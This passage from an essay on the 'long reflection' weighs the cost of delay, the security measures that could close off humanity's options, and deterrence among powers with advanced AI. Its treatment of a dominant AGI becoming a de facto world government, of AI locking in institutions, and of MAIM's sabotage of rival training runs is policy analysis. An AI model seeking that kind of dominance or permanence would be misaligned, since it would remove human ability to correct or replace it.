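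Ord's estimate of how quickly galaxies become unreachable leads to a similar result. About 20 billion are reachable now, and he puts the loss at roughly three a year. Losing 1 percent of the reachable volume would take 50 million years, and losing 20 percent would take about a billion years. He concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, or the quality of what people eventually did in each galaxy, by one part in five billion.

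If a civilization only just met the standard of one in a million a year, the remaining risk would still account for 5,000 times as much expected loss as the lost galaxies. The two losses would be equal only if the risk fell to one in five billion a year. Risk is therefore likely to remain the main source of loss from waiting long after most people would call the world safe.

The physical estimates could change. Galaxies become permanently unreachable only because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), a reference article on cosmology, states that a universe without acceleration would have no event horizon, the limit on how far a signal sent today can ever travel. Ord also calculates that stars will radiate away less than 0.1 percent of their mass, so the wasted starlight may matter little to a civilization that can extract energy from the rest.

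The ethical assumptions matter more. Bostrom's comparison suits total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, no matter who enjoys it or when they live. The comparison assumes that most future lives would be worth living and that creating more of them makes the world better. Someone who cares about average well-being need not regret losing a billion galaxies to delay, and someone who expects the settlers to be miserable would prefer to delay.

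Discounting future well-being gives a strong reason against a long reflection, even one that carries no risk. If well-being counts for 0.1 percent less with each year that passes, a good outcome that begins 10,000 years later is worth only about one 22,000th as much. But a person who discounts at this rate would also care little about most of the future that the reflection is meant to improve. People who count only the interests of those now alive would want the benefits within their own lifetimes, unless medicine had already made those lifetimes very long.

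The calculation should also include the roughly 400 generations who would live during a 10,000-year reflection. If they flourished, as MacAskill imagines, their lives would add to the future's value, and waiting would lose even less value than these estimates suggest. If they had to live under heavy restrictions for the sake of their descendants, the loss would be greater.

### The years before security

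If humanity does become safe and can tell that it has, the reply succeeds for anyone who gives the distant future full weight. The objection then applies to the period before humanity is safe. Ord's estimates imply a risk of 0.077 percent a year from all dangers except AI. At that rate, a 13-year delay in becoming safe would reduce the chance of survival as much as the whole 10,000-year reflection that followed.

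Ord and MacAskill accept that this period calls for action. But some of that action requires decisions that are among the largest humanity will ever make. People would have to choose whether to build superintelligence and who should control it, how closely to watch laboratories that could make a pathogen, and how much power to give a body that could stop a war. Waiting 10,000 years to choose well would defeat the purpose, because civilization would face the present dangers the whole time. People would therefore have to make these choices before the long reflection, and some of the choices could limit what it can change.

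## Whether the means of becoming safe close off options

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) doubted that people could eliminate existential risk without first making momentous and irreversible decisions. The economist Robin Hanson took up the point a year later.

1. A long reflection is safe only if existential risk is close to zero, and getting it that low would take very large changes in how the world is governed. Stocker suggests that it might take a global government or a single dominant power.
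2. Changes that large are hard to reverse.
3. How to govern the world, and what to forbid, are among the questions that the reflection is supposed to answer.
4. So humanity would have to answer some of its largest questions before the reflection began, while its judgement was still as poor as the case for waiting says it is.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If later generations could undo a security measure without too great a sacrifice, they could still reconsider the question it had settled, and the conclusion would not hold for that measure.

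Ord had partly anticipated the objection. In a passage that Hanson quotes, he guesses that existential security needs only the "bare minimum" of binding international rules, enough to stop one or two countries from putting everyone's future at risk. He also warns that a world with a single point of control could lock in bad values. But Hanson says the reflection would need a far stronger authority than nuclear safety does. Besides preventing catastrophes, somebody would have to stop billions of people from making irreversible choices too soon, and Ord's minimum might not be enough for that.

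According to the EA Forum's entry on the long reflection, security and reflection may not be two separate stages. Humanity would instead pursue both at once, giving up a little of one for the other.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

How drastic safety measures must be depends on which technologies are possible. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

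The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing serious crimes, and the world has no reliable way to settle disputes that involve vital national interests. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

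Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people in today's population. To protect cities, the police would have to catch every one of them in advance. Other dangerous technologies would tempt governments, for example a weapon that gave a decisive advantage to whichever side struck first. Only an authority able to restrain states could address that danger, however good policing at home became.

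Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that only extremely effective policing combined with strong global governance would give general protection, which he considers a reason to develop both. He does not conclude that the world should do so, because he accepts that the drawbacks are weighty and barely discusses them in his paper. For now, he proposes modest steps, such as tracking laboratory equipment, checking the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous pathogens, and having a few closely watched companies synthesize DNA for everyone else.

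Bostrom adds that such steps cover only some of the dangers. A full surveillance system would take many years to build but might be needed with only days of warning. One answer is to build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to activate the system fully.

His argument applies less directly to the long reflection than it may seem. He counts the death of 15 percent of humanity as devastation, so a world could be vulnerable in his sense and still face little existential risk. Vulnerability can also end. If vaccines and air filters eventually made engineered pathogens harmless, nobody would need to watch laboratories any more. Stocker's objection is strongest for dangers that will never have an affordable defence, because the measures against them would have to last as long as the dangers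 do.

### What each measure would close

A ban on particular technologies closes off the fewest options. It lowers the risk from whatever it forbids, but it doesn't reduce existing or unforeseen dangers, and people lose the benefits of the forbidden technology while the ban lasts. Governments can repeal it, although after several generations few people might remember how to do the work safely. Its main weakness is that it can stop useful work without stopping dangerous work. Companies that want cheap reactor fuel would probably obey a ban on enriching uranium with lasers, while a government that wanted bombs might not. A ban on risky biology could stop people from developing a vaccine that would have made the ban unnecessary.

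Universal surveillance would lower the risk from individuals and small groups. In Bostrom's most extreme version, everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 percent of the world's income. It would not restrain governments and might make them more dangerous, since states with tight control over their own people have fought the bloodiest wars. It would also damage the reflection directly. People who believe their every word is recorded tend to stick to safe opinions, and the moral views that later prove correct may be unpopular at first, as opposition to slavery once was. The cameras would be technically easy to switch off, but the people running them could see anyone organizing to do it.

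A singleton is a single decision-making body at the top level of the world that can prevent threats to its own position. It could be a world government, a dominant country or an AI system. A singleton could end arms races and wars between great powers, but it would remove the chance to compare alternatives. Bostrom calls it a single point of failure, because a regime captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. Undoing it would be harder than overthrowing any past government, since there would be no foreign power to shelter exiles or help with rebuilding.

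A permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe, so the chance of one should be counted in the hazard rate. Ord's estimates put non-AI risk at 0.077 percent a year. A world government that removed nine-tenths of that risk would make humanity safer as long as its own chance of becoming a permanent tyranny stayed below about 0.07 percent a year. That limit is lenient compared with the one needed for the reflection to be low-risk over 10,000 years, which is below one in a million a year. No constitution has a record that could show its chance of becoming a tyranny is that low.

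Settling other worlds would protect humanity from disasters confined to one planet, but the farther away the settlements were, the more options they would close. People on Mars would be minutes away by radio and would depend on supplies from Earth for a long time, so people on both planets could still deliberate together and change course. Settlers or self-replicating probes sent to other stars could not be recalled, and if they fortified what they reached, later arrivals might be unable to dislodge them. Settlements far enough away to give real protection would therefore be impossible to undo.

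A dominant, well-aligned AI might lower nearly every risk at once, including the risk from other AI systems. Which options it closed would depend on its goals and on who could change them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how an AI might become dominant without anyone planning it. The first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do almost any intellectual work, has to be loyal to someone, and the obvious choice is the board of the project that builds it. If that AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could disarm every rival and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. The board would then be a world government in practice, though it had been chosen to run a research project. Such a system could be undone only by people its builders had made it accept correction from.

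### Why AI could make institutions last

States in the historical record lasted about 200 years on average. Rulers die, their successors want different things, soldiers change sides, and neighbours invade. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove each of these causes of change. Software can be copied exactly, and error correction can keep the copies identical as long as somebody maintains the hardware. An institution run by such systems could store its founding aims as working minds instead of a written constitution, whose meaning later readers can dispute. If officials disagreed about what the founders wanted, they could run an early copy and ask it. If a system's values seemed to have shifted, they could replace it with a version from before the shift.

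AI police and soldiers built in the same way would not mutiny. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution that also faced no serious military rival could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this would be technically feasible. People would have to work out how to give AI the intended values, and enough powerful countries would have to set up the institution or submit to it.

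The idea of lock-in previously had little detailed support. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who had argued that this century might settle the long-run future, called his own treatment of it "hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues fill in much of the mechanism, but one step is still uncertain, because people seem to hold their values as a mix of habits and intuitions that new experience can alter, and AI systems may too. Restoring old copies of an AI system would undo such changes, but copies that never learned from experience might handle new situations badly. Having old copies check newer copies' decisions would reduce the problem if the old copies could understand those decisions.

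*What is lock-in*, an overview of definitions, cites one from Riedel, under which an AGI's values are locked in if they are stable and the AGI is a singleton. Such stability would make an AI-run institution both useful and dangerous as the guardian of a long reflection. It could avoid the 50 or so handovers that a 10,000-year wait would otherwise involve, but a mistake in its founding instructions, which an ordinary successor might have corrected, could last as long as the institution.

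### A reflection that never ends

Hanson fears that people would keep the regime even after it had served its purpose. Generations raised in a world that forbade irreversible change would come to see that world as normal and then as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could prevent it, and the regime might continue forever. Stocker similarly asks, if humanity really could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project, "why would we ever want to stop?"

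Hanson assumes the regime would have to create a taste for stability. Most people before the industrial revolution lived in societies that changed very slowly, so people may already have that taste, which makes his worry more plausible. An endless reflection would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition if it permanently gave up most of what humanity could have achieved. It would still be far better than extinction or a cruel tyranny, since the people living through it might flourish.

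A fixed end date would answer Hanson, but nobody can know in advance how long the reflection will take. Participants could instead agree at the start on what happens if they never reach consensus, such as a division of resources among the main groups or a vote under rules chosen beforehand. This agreement would itself be a large decision made early, but it would stop a minority from prolonging the reflection by refusing to agree to anything.

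### Locking in the power to change

MacAskill accepts part of the objection. In *What We Owe the Future* he describes a lock-in paradox, in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a thorough lock-in of values. Germany's constitution is a small example, because it forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a critical post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes his fallback position that if some lock-in is bound to happen, people should aim for open-minded and exploratory values. In the longer passage that Hanson reproduces in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill also gives the wish to keep options open as a reason to prevent smaller lock-ins along the way.

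This suggests thin rules, which protect only people's ability to revise everything else. They might guarantee free speech, the right to leave one's country, and regular votes, and forbid anyone to seize permanent power. Thin rules close few options that thoughtful people would miss, and they are a good defence against dogma and tyranny. They do much less against a pathogen. A rule against releasing one is also thin, but enforcing it without exception might require inspectors in every laboratory or, in Bostrom's extreme case, a camera on every person. Ord's bare minimum of constraints might therefore need extensive enforcement, and the enforcers would be hard to remove.

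Dividing authority makes enforcers easier to remove. Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before a surveillance system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a legitimate decision. He thinks cryptography might make this workable but leaves open how likely that is in practice.

Forethought's note would both divide control of an AGI project and put an expiry date on its rules. A coalition of democratic countries would run the project under interim rules, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a set number of years, when people would have had more time to think and AI to help them. The precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite organization that began under interim rules in 1964 and adopted permanent ones in 1973. Votes would be weighted by country, and the weights would be fixed so that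 no country could outvote the rest by creating digital citizens. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that fixed weights could become very unfair over time, and they hold all of these proposals tentatively. Intelsat was also an easier case, because its largest member, the United States, could tolerate giving up some control over satellites, whereas the members of an AGI project would be renegotiating control of the world.

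MacAskill's later essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines viatopia as a stage at which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows which. The long reflection is one proposal for such a stage. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks a final destination, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together. His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, a wide range of possible futures, and collective debate in which better arguments tend to win.

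Viatopia is easier to defend against Stocker because it doesn't require people to postpone every large choice until they are safe. They could set up a world body or build superintelligence first, as long as excellent futures stayed within reach. But viatopia also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, which is itself a mild lock-in. MacAskill leaves the concrete design to later essays, so this essay sets a standard for judging security measures but doesn't yet show that any measure meets it.

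### A surveillance treaty with an expiry date

Suppose governments sign a treaty to prevent engineered pandemics. It creates an agency that can watch, in real time, anyone able to make a pathogen. The treaty expires after 20 years unless its members vote to renew it, and the agency advises them on how much danger remains. Decades later, better vaccines and air filters make the surveillance unnecessary.

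The treaty could be hard to end, even though it lapses unless renewed. The agency controls most of the evidence about whether the danger has passed, and a government that uses the same cameras against its opponents has its own reason to vote for renewal. Each renewal may also make the next more likely, as the agency grows and critics learn to keep quiet. The table compares two invented cases, starting from the first vote after the danger has passed. In one, every vote has an even chance of ending the treaty. In the other, the first vote has an even chance, and each renewal halves the chance that the next vote will end it.

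| Votes held | Still in force, constant chance of ending | Still in force, halving chance of ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 13% | 33% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 29% |
| No limit | Zero | 29% |

If the chance of ending the treaty is the same at every vote, the treaty is sure to end eventually. If that chance halves with each vote, the treaty has a 29 percent chance of lasting forever, for the same reason that a civilization can survive forever if its yearly risk falls fast enough. Nearly all of the chance that it ends comes from the first three votes. After three renewals, the chance that it will ever end is 12 percent.

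Expiry dates have had mixed results. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to expire in 2005. Congress renewed them repeatedly, narrowed one of the most disputed in 2015, and let them lapse in 2020. These expiry dates eventually worked, but in a country with independent courts, a free press and legislators whom the surveillance agencies did not control.

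The obvious fix is to take the renewal vote away from those the treaty empowers. For example, renewal could require the consent of five independent bodies with no access to the surveillance, so a captured agency would have to win over all five. But if each body had a 2 percent chance of mistakenly refusing while the danger persisted, the treaty would have about a 10 percent chance of lapsing at any given vote and a 64 percent chance of lapsing within ten votes. Requiring consensus to end the treaty would make a premature end less likely, but it would create the endless regime that Hanson fears.

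Neither error has to be fatal if the treaty ends in stages. If a renewal vote failed, general surveillance could stop while DNA synthesis stayed with a few monitored companies, and the bodies could briefly restore the wider powers if a threat reappeared. The first votes should come early, before the agency can entrench itself. AI inspectors could help if their builders made them stop working on the expiry date unless all five bodies had consented to renewal. That would use the permanence Finnveden and colleagues describe to enforce the treaty's end, but it would fail if the agency could retrain the inspectors.

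With these changes, the treaty is a reasonable answer to Stocker, at least for a danger that has a foreseeable technical solution. If engineered pathogens could never be made harmless, humanity would have to keep renewing the treaty for as long as the reflection lasted, or about 500 times in 10,000 years.

### Lost options and lost value

Irreversible decisions differ enormously in how much value they put out of reach, but Stocker and Hanson write as though making any of them before the reflection defeats the reflection's purpose. A permanent ban on thousands of designs for biological weapons would close thousands of options and sacrifice almost no value. A single rule against creating digital minds might forfeit most of the future's value, if the best futures contain mainly digital people, or prevent a disaster, if such minds would suffer.

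Before the reflection, nobody knows which options matter most. Suppose there are ten possible futures, each equally likely to be the best, and a security measure permanently rules out two of them. If every future except the best is worthless, the measure reduces the expected value of surviving by 20 percent. If the next best available future is worth 70 percent as much, the reduction is 6 percent. Suppose the measure also raises the chance of surviving 1,000 years from 46 percent, the figure implied by Ord's estimates without AI, to 55 percent. In the first case, the overall expected value falls from 46 to 44 percent of the maximum, so the measure is a mistake. In the second, it rises to 52 percent, so the measure is worthwhile even though it is irreversible.

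Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives reasons to expect something closer to the second case. They argue against the view that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. For example, different groups may divide the future's resources and put only some of them to good use. If they are right, a security measure that closes some good options can leave much of the future's value intact. They also warn that, even without an existential catastrophe, this century could lock in values, institutions and shares of resources that shape everything afterwards, so partial losses should be counted too.

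By the same reasoning, some measures are much worse than others that lower risk equally. If a treaty wrongly forbids a technology, civilization loses the value of that technology until someone repeals the treaty. A permanent ruling group can block every option it dislikes, including ones not yet discovered, and can also stop anyone from correcting its other mistakes.

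## Deterrence and war among several powers with advanced AI

A civilization that refuses to give any one group permanent power will probably be multipolar, meaning that several independent actors hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. This keeps any of them from imposing its values on everyone, but it also leaves no one able to stop them from fighting one another. They would have to remain at peace for as long as the civilization deliberates about its largest decisions.

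American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* describes lasting stability between nuclear rivals as a condition in which neither has an incentive to strike first, crises are manageable and arms races stay under control. A long reflection also needs the yearly chance of war to be very low. To keep total existential risk to 1 percent over 300 years, the yearly risk must stay below about one in 30,000. If one nuclear war in a hundred would be an existential catastrophe, and there were no other dangers, the chance of nuclear war would have to stay below one in 300 a year for a 300-year reflection, or one in 10,000 a year for a reflection lasting 10,000 years.

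Each additional power makes the 300-year standard harder to meet. Three powers form three pairs of possible enemies, while six form 15. If each pair had a one in 3,000 chance of nuclear war each year, three powers would meet the standard but six would not. Alliances could reduce the number of dangerous pairs, but they could also draw more countries into a war.

### Why nuclear rivals hold back

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways an attacker could remove that ability. It could destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles that survive. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads,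 so an attacker that missed even one submarine could face ruinous retaliation.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He likens a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of escalation. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, but they can't force it to give up anything it cares about enough.

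Secure nuclear forces could keep a weaker country safe, which would help during a long wait because rivals are unlikely to stay equal. If one economy grows by 3 percent a year and another by 2 percent, the ratio between them increases about 19-fold in 300 years. But each serious crisis would be a new contest over which side will accept the greater risk of disaster.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. The prize must be worth more than

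V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the chance of disarming the enemy completely, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of mounting the attack. If I is negligible and π is 50 percent, the prize must be worth at least D. At 90 percent it must be worth only a ninth of D, and at 99 percent about a hundredth. Real leaders would probably demand better odds than the formula requires before risking their own cities, but it shows that AI could weaken deterrence without making a first strike certain to succeed.

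### How AI could expose or protect the weapons

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and the ocean is vast and noisy. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite images of a submarine's wake. It could also search satellite images for the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, which would shrink the area an attacker had to bombard. It could help missile defences tell warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least certain about cyberattacks on command networks, which might delay retaliation long enough for other attacks to succeed.

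The defender has many cheap countermeasures, such as playing recordings of submarines underwater, hanging netting over roads and building dummy launchers. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell their commanders to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

An attacker needs nearly everything to work at once. If it must destroy ten submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and has a 99 percent chance of success against each, it has only a 33 percent chance of destroying them all, assuming the chances are independent. It would need 99.9 percent against each target to reach 90 percent overall. The assumption of independence is the weak point of this calculation, because a single breakthrough in detection might reveal every submarine, or a single undetected trick might save them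 all.

AI could also strengthen deterrence. It might make early warning more accurate and find flaws in a country's own command networks before an enemy does. Fearon suggests that if both sides could penetrate each other's military computers, neither could trust its own systems to work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

The effect on decision time is more worrying. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reviews the argument that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to respond that countries may need automated retaliation. It also describes a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Biased assessments contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert during NATO's Able Archer exercise. According to research cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), automated systems may make nuclear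 threats more credible because they reduce human control.

Measures that preserve a country's ability to launch a second strike can make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy mentions driving missile trucks faster and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. A country might keep its deterrent this way but raise the yearly chance of nuclear war.

### How likely AI is to undermine deterrence

Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike. Such a strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to retaliate, such as smuggling bombs into a city or using Russia's Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

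In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost, rather than physics, has so far prevented a strike that could disarm a nuclear rival. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker for each missile it stops. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth. A country with a large AI lead could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with enough radar satellites and underwater drones to track every submarine.

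Judging by Pimpale's own figures, the estimate of a tenfold cost reduction is possible but not conservative. At two rocket companies, research and administration account for roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by a factor of three to five. Pimpale points out that production includes a good deal of office work, and that many components are expensive mainly because of design and testing.

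The disagreement depends largely on whether AI advances faster than the defender can adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of America's first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. If AI produced a century of technological progress in a few years, such a programme would be obsolete before it finished. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons would protect a country without comparable AI only temporarily.

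Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a lasting loss of deterrence unlikely, but they take temporary windows of vulnerability seriously. A country could see a rival filling the ocean with sensors and respond, but it might not notice if the rival suddenly became much better at interpreting data it already had.

For the next decade or so, Fearon has the stronger case against a planned first strike, because low-tech countermeasures are already available. Winter-Levy cites one expert's judgement that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for 20 years and beyond, but a 300-year reflection would need deterrence to hold for far longer than 20 years.

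Pimpale suggests that precise, low-yield weapons could reduce the death toll of a successful disarming strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands. Such a war would be less likely to end humanity but perhaps easier to start. The strike could also leave the winner free to impose a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Nuclear deterrence discourages countries from using weapons they already have. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to discourage them from building superintelligence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It works in four steps:

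1. One country makes a bid for superintelligence. This threatens its rivals whether it succeeds, and can dominate them, or loses control of the system.
2. The rivals notice in time.
3. They threaten to disable the project, first by secretly corrupting training runs, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres.
4. The country expects to lose its investment, so it holds back.

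In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They think threats of sabotage are likely anyway and should be made stabilizing. The original proposal recommends agreeing in advance on how responses would escalate, making data centres more transparent and building them far from cities.

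The second step is the weakest. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observes that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, but progress towards superintelligence has no equally obvious one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find each other's progress harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Better algorithms would make this even harder, because a country could do more with fewer chips. Announcing a precise red line would help, but Karl Mueller of RAND warns that an opponent could then safely go right up to it.

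Attribution is a problem in the third step. Unlike the victim of a missile strike, the victim of a corrupted training run might not know who did it, or whether anyone did. Secret sabotage is therefore hard to punish, and a country might blame a rival for its own engineers' mistake.

Deterrence by sabotage also depends on the sabotage working. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the systems but weak enough to let rival governments watch and disrupt the projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if defences against hacking and spying improved greatly, only the threat of missiles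 would remain, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable.

Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. The threat of mutual destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by attacking first, but MAIM requires countries to be ready to attack first on ambiguous evidence. It could also encourage countries to rush, since one that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might be able to block their attack. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), an earlier commentary, called the likely result a "hair-trigger" balance.

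These faults become more serious the longer the wait lasts. Suppose there is a 6 percent chance each year that one side mistakes ordinary research for a bid for superintelligence and attacks, and that one such attack in ten leads to nuclear war. The chance of nuclear war is then 0.6 percent a year, which comes to 3 percent over five years and 84 percent over 300. The five-year risk might be acceptable if the alternative were a reckless race. MAIM could perhaps keep the peace while governments negotiated something better, but it is poorly suited to a long reflection.

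### Why a growing lead tempts others to strike early

Fearon also helped develop the standard bargaining account of war. War is costly, so both sides could usually do better by agreeing on a division that reflects who would probably win. They may still fight if power is shifting, because the rising side can't bind itself to honour the agreement once it is stronger.

Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 100, of which 5 comes this year and 95 later. A war would settle the matter permanently, but each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Each has an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 40 to A (half of 100, minus 10). By next year, AI will raise B's chance of winning to 90 percent. B could then get 75.5 by fighting (90 percent of 95, minus 10), so it would leave A no more than 19.5. Even if B gave up the whole 5 this year, peace would be worth at most 24.5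 to A, which is less than the 40 from fighting now.

A therefore does better by attacking now. Both would prefer a settlement that gave A 45 and B 55, but A has no reason to believe B would keep to it. This problem arises because B's chance of winning is rising so quickly. If it rose by only one or two percentage points a year, B could compensate A with a larger share each year, and A would never gain by attacking.

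The threat of nuclear retaliation can preserve peace even during a sudden shift in power. If war would do 60 units of harm to each side, fighting now is worth −10 to A, so A would rather accept nothing. But if A's leaders expect B to disarm their country soon and subjugate it, an outcome they value at −50, they would prefer to fight. An AI lead that threatened a rival's second strike could therefore create the motive for a preventive war and remove the main reason to avoid one.

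A preventive war over advanced AI may still be unlikely. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability low in absolute terms, and think a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate such an attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies develop AGI first, then copy their work and apply it better.

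All of this depends on what leaders believe, and they may be wrong about how close a rival is. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that racing makes developers cut corners on safety and security. If Kreps is right about the uncertainty, an agreement to stop just short of superintelligence could prolong the period in which each side most fears the other. This is another reason to begin a pause early, while nobody is close to superintelligence.

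Mazarr expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly, which would give rivals time to adjust. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, stay close enough in ability that neither fears defeat, and disperse and protect their infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or slowing it. These measures are less provocative than threats of sabotage, but they would have little time to work if AI began replacing the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects. Inspectors would also find it harder to monitor dispersed and protected data centres under a treaty.

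### Whether defence could come to dominate

If defence became much easier than attack, rivals would have less to fear from one another and less reason to strike early. Fearon expects this shift toward defence in land warfare once several countries have advanced AI. Invading troops have to cross open ground, where better sensors and drones can find them. A country that adopted the technology first might still seize territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the American military use AI for deception and for fielding large numbers of weapons, among other things. Both could also help a defender hide what it needs to protect and replace what it loses.

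Protecting cities from nuclear weapons is far harder. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a missile defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. A shield that protected only one country would be dangerous even if it worked, because that country could attack without fearing retaliation, and its rivals would have a reason to act before it was finished. Shields that protected everyone equally would be much safer, but the countries would have to complete them at about the same time and find a way to stop smuggled bombs.

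With biological weapons, Fearon worries less about governments, which other governments can deter, than about individuals and small groups. The threat of retaliation can't deter someone who is anonymous or wants to die. Peace among the great powers would not remove this danger, although governments that didn't fear one another could cooperate against it more easily.

The most likely outcome is that borders become easier to defend while cities remain vulnerable. Countries would then have little hope of conquering one another, but peace would still depend on the fear of retaliation, and nuclear war would remain a state risk.

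### What the record since 1945 shows

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and rival powers have had them since 1949. The table shows how likely 77 years without nuclear war would be at different yearly levels of risk, and what each level would mean for a 300-year reflection.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of none in 77 years | Chance of none in the next 300 |
|---|---|---|
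| 3% | 10% | 1 in 9,300 |
| 1% | 46% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% |

The long peace rules out only rates of war above about 3 percent a year, by the one in ten test used for the fossil record. It roughly doubles the odds that the annual rate is 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent, but hardly helps to distinguish 0.1 percent from 0.01 percent.

Near misses provide some further evidence about the risk of war. A World Economic Forum article (2018) recounts how a Soviet officer reported a false alarm, then saw his computer show one missile launch after another. This happened in 1983, a few weeks before the Able Archer exercise. Two scares so close together suggest that the risk rises sharply in tense periods, which a single yearly rate would not show. Historians can also interpret the same events in opposite ways, as evidence that war nearly broke out or that human judgement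 prevented it.

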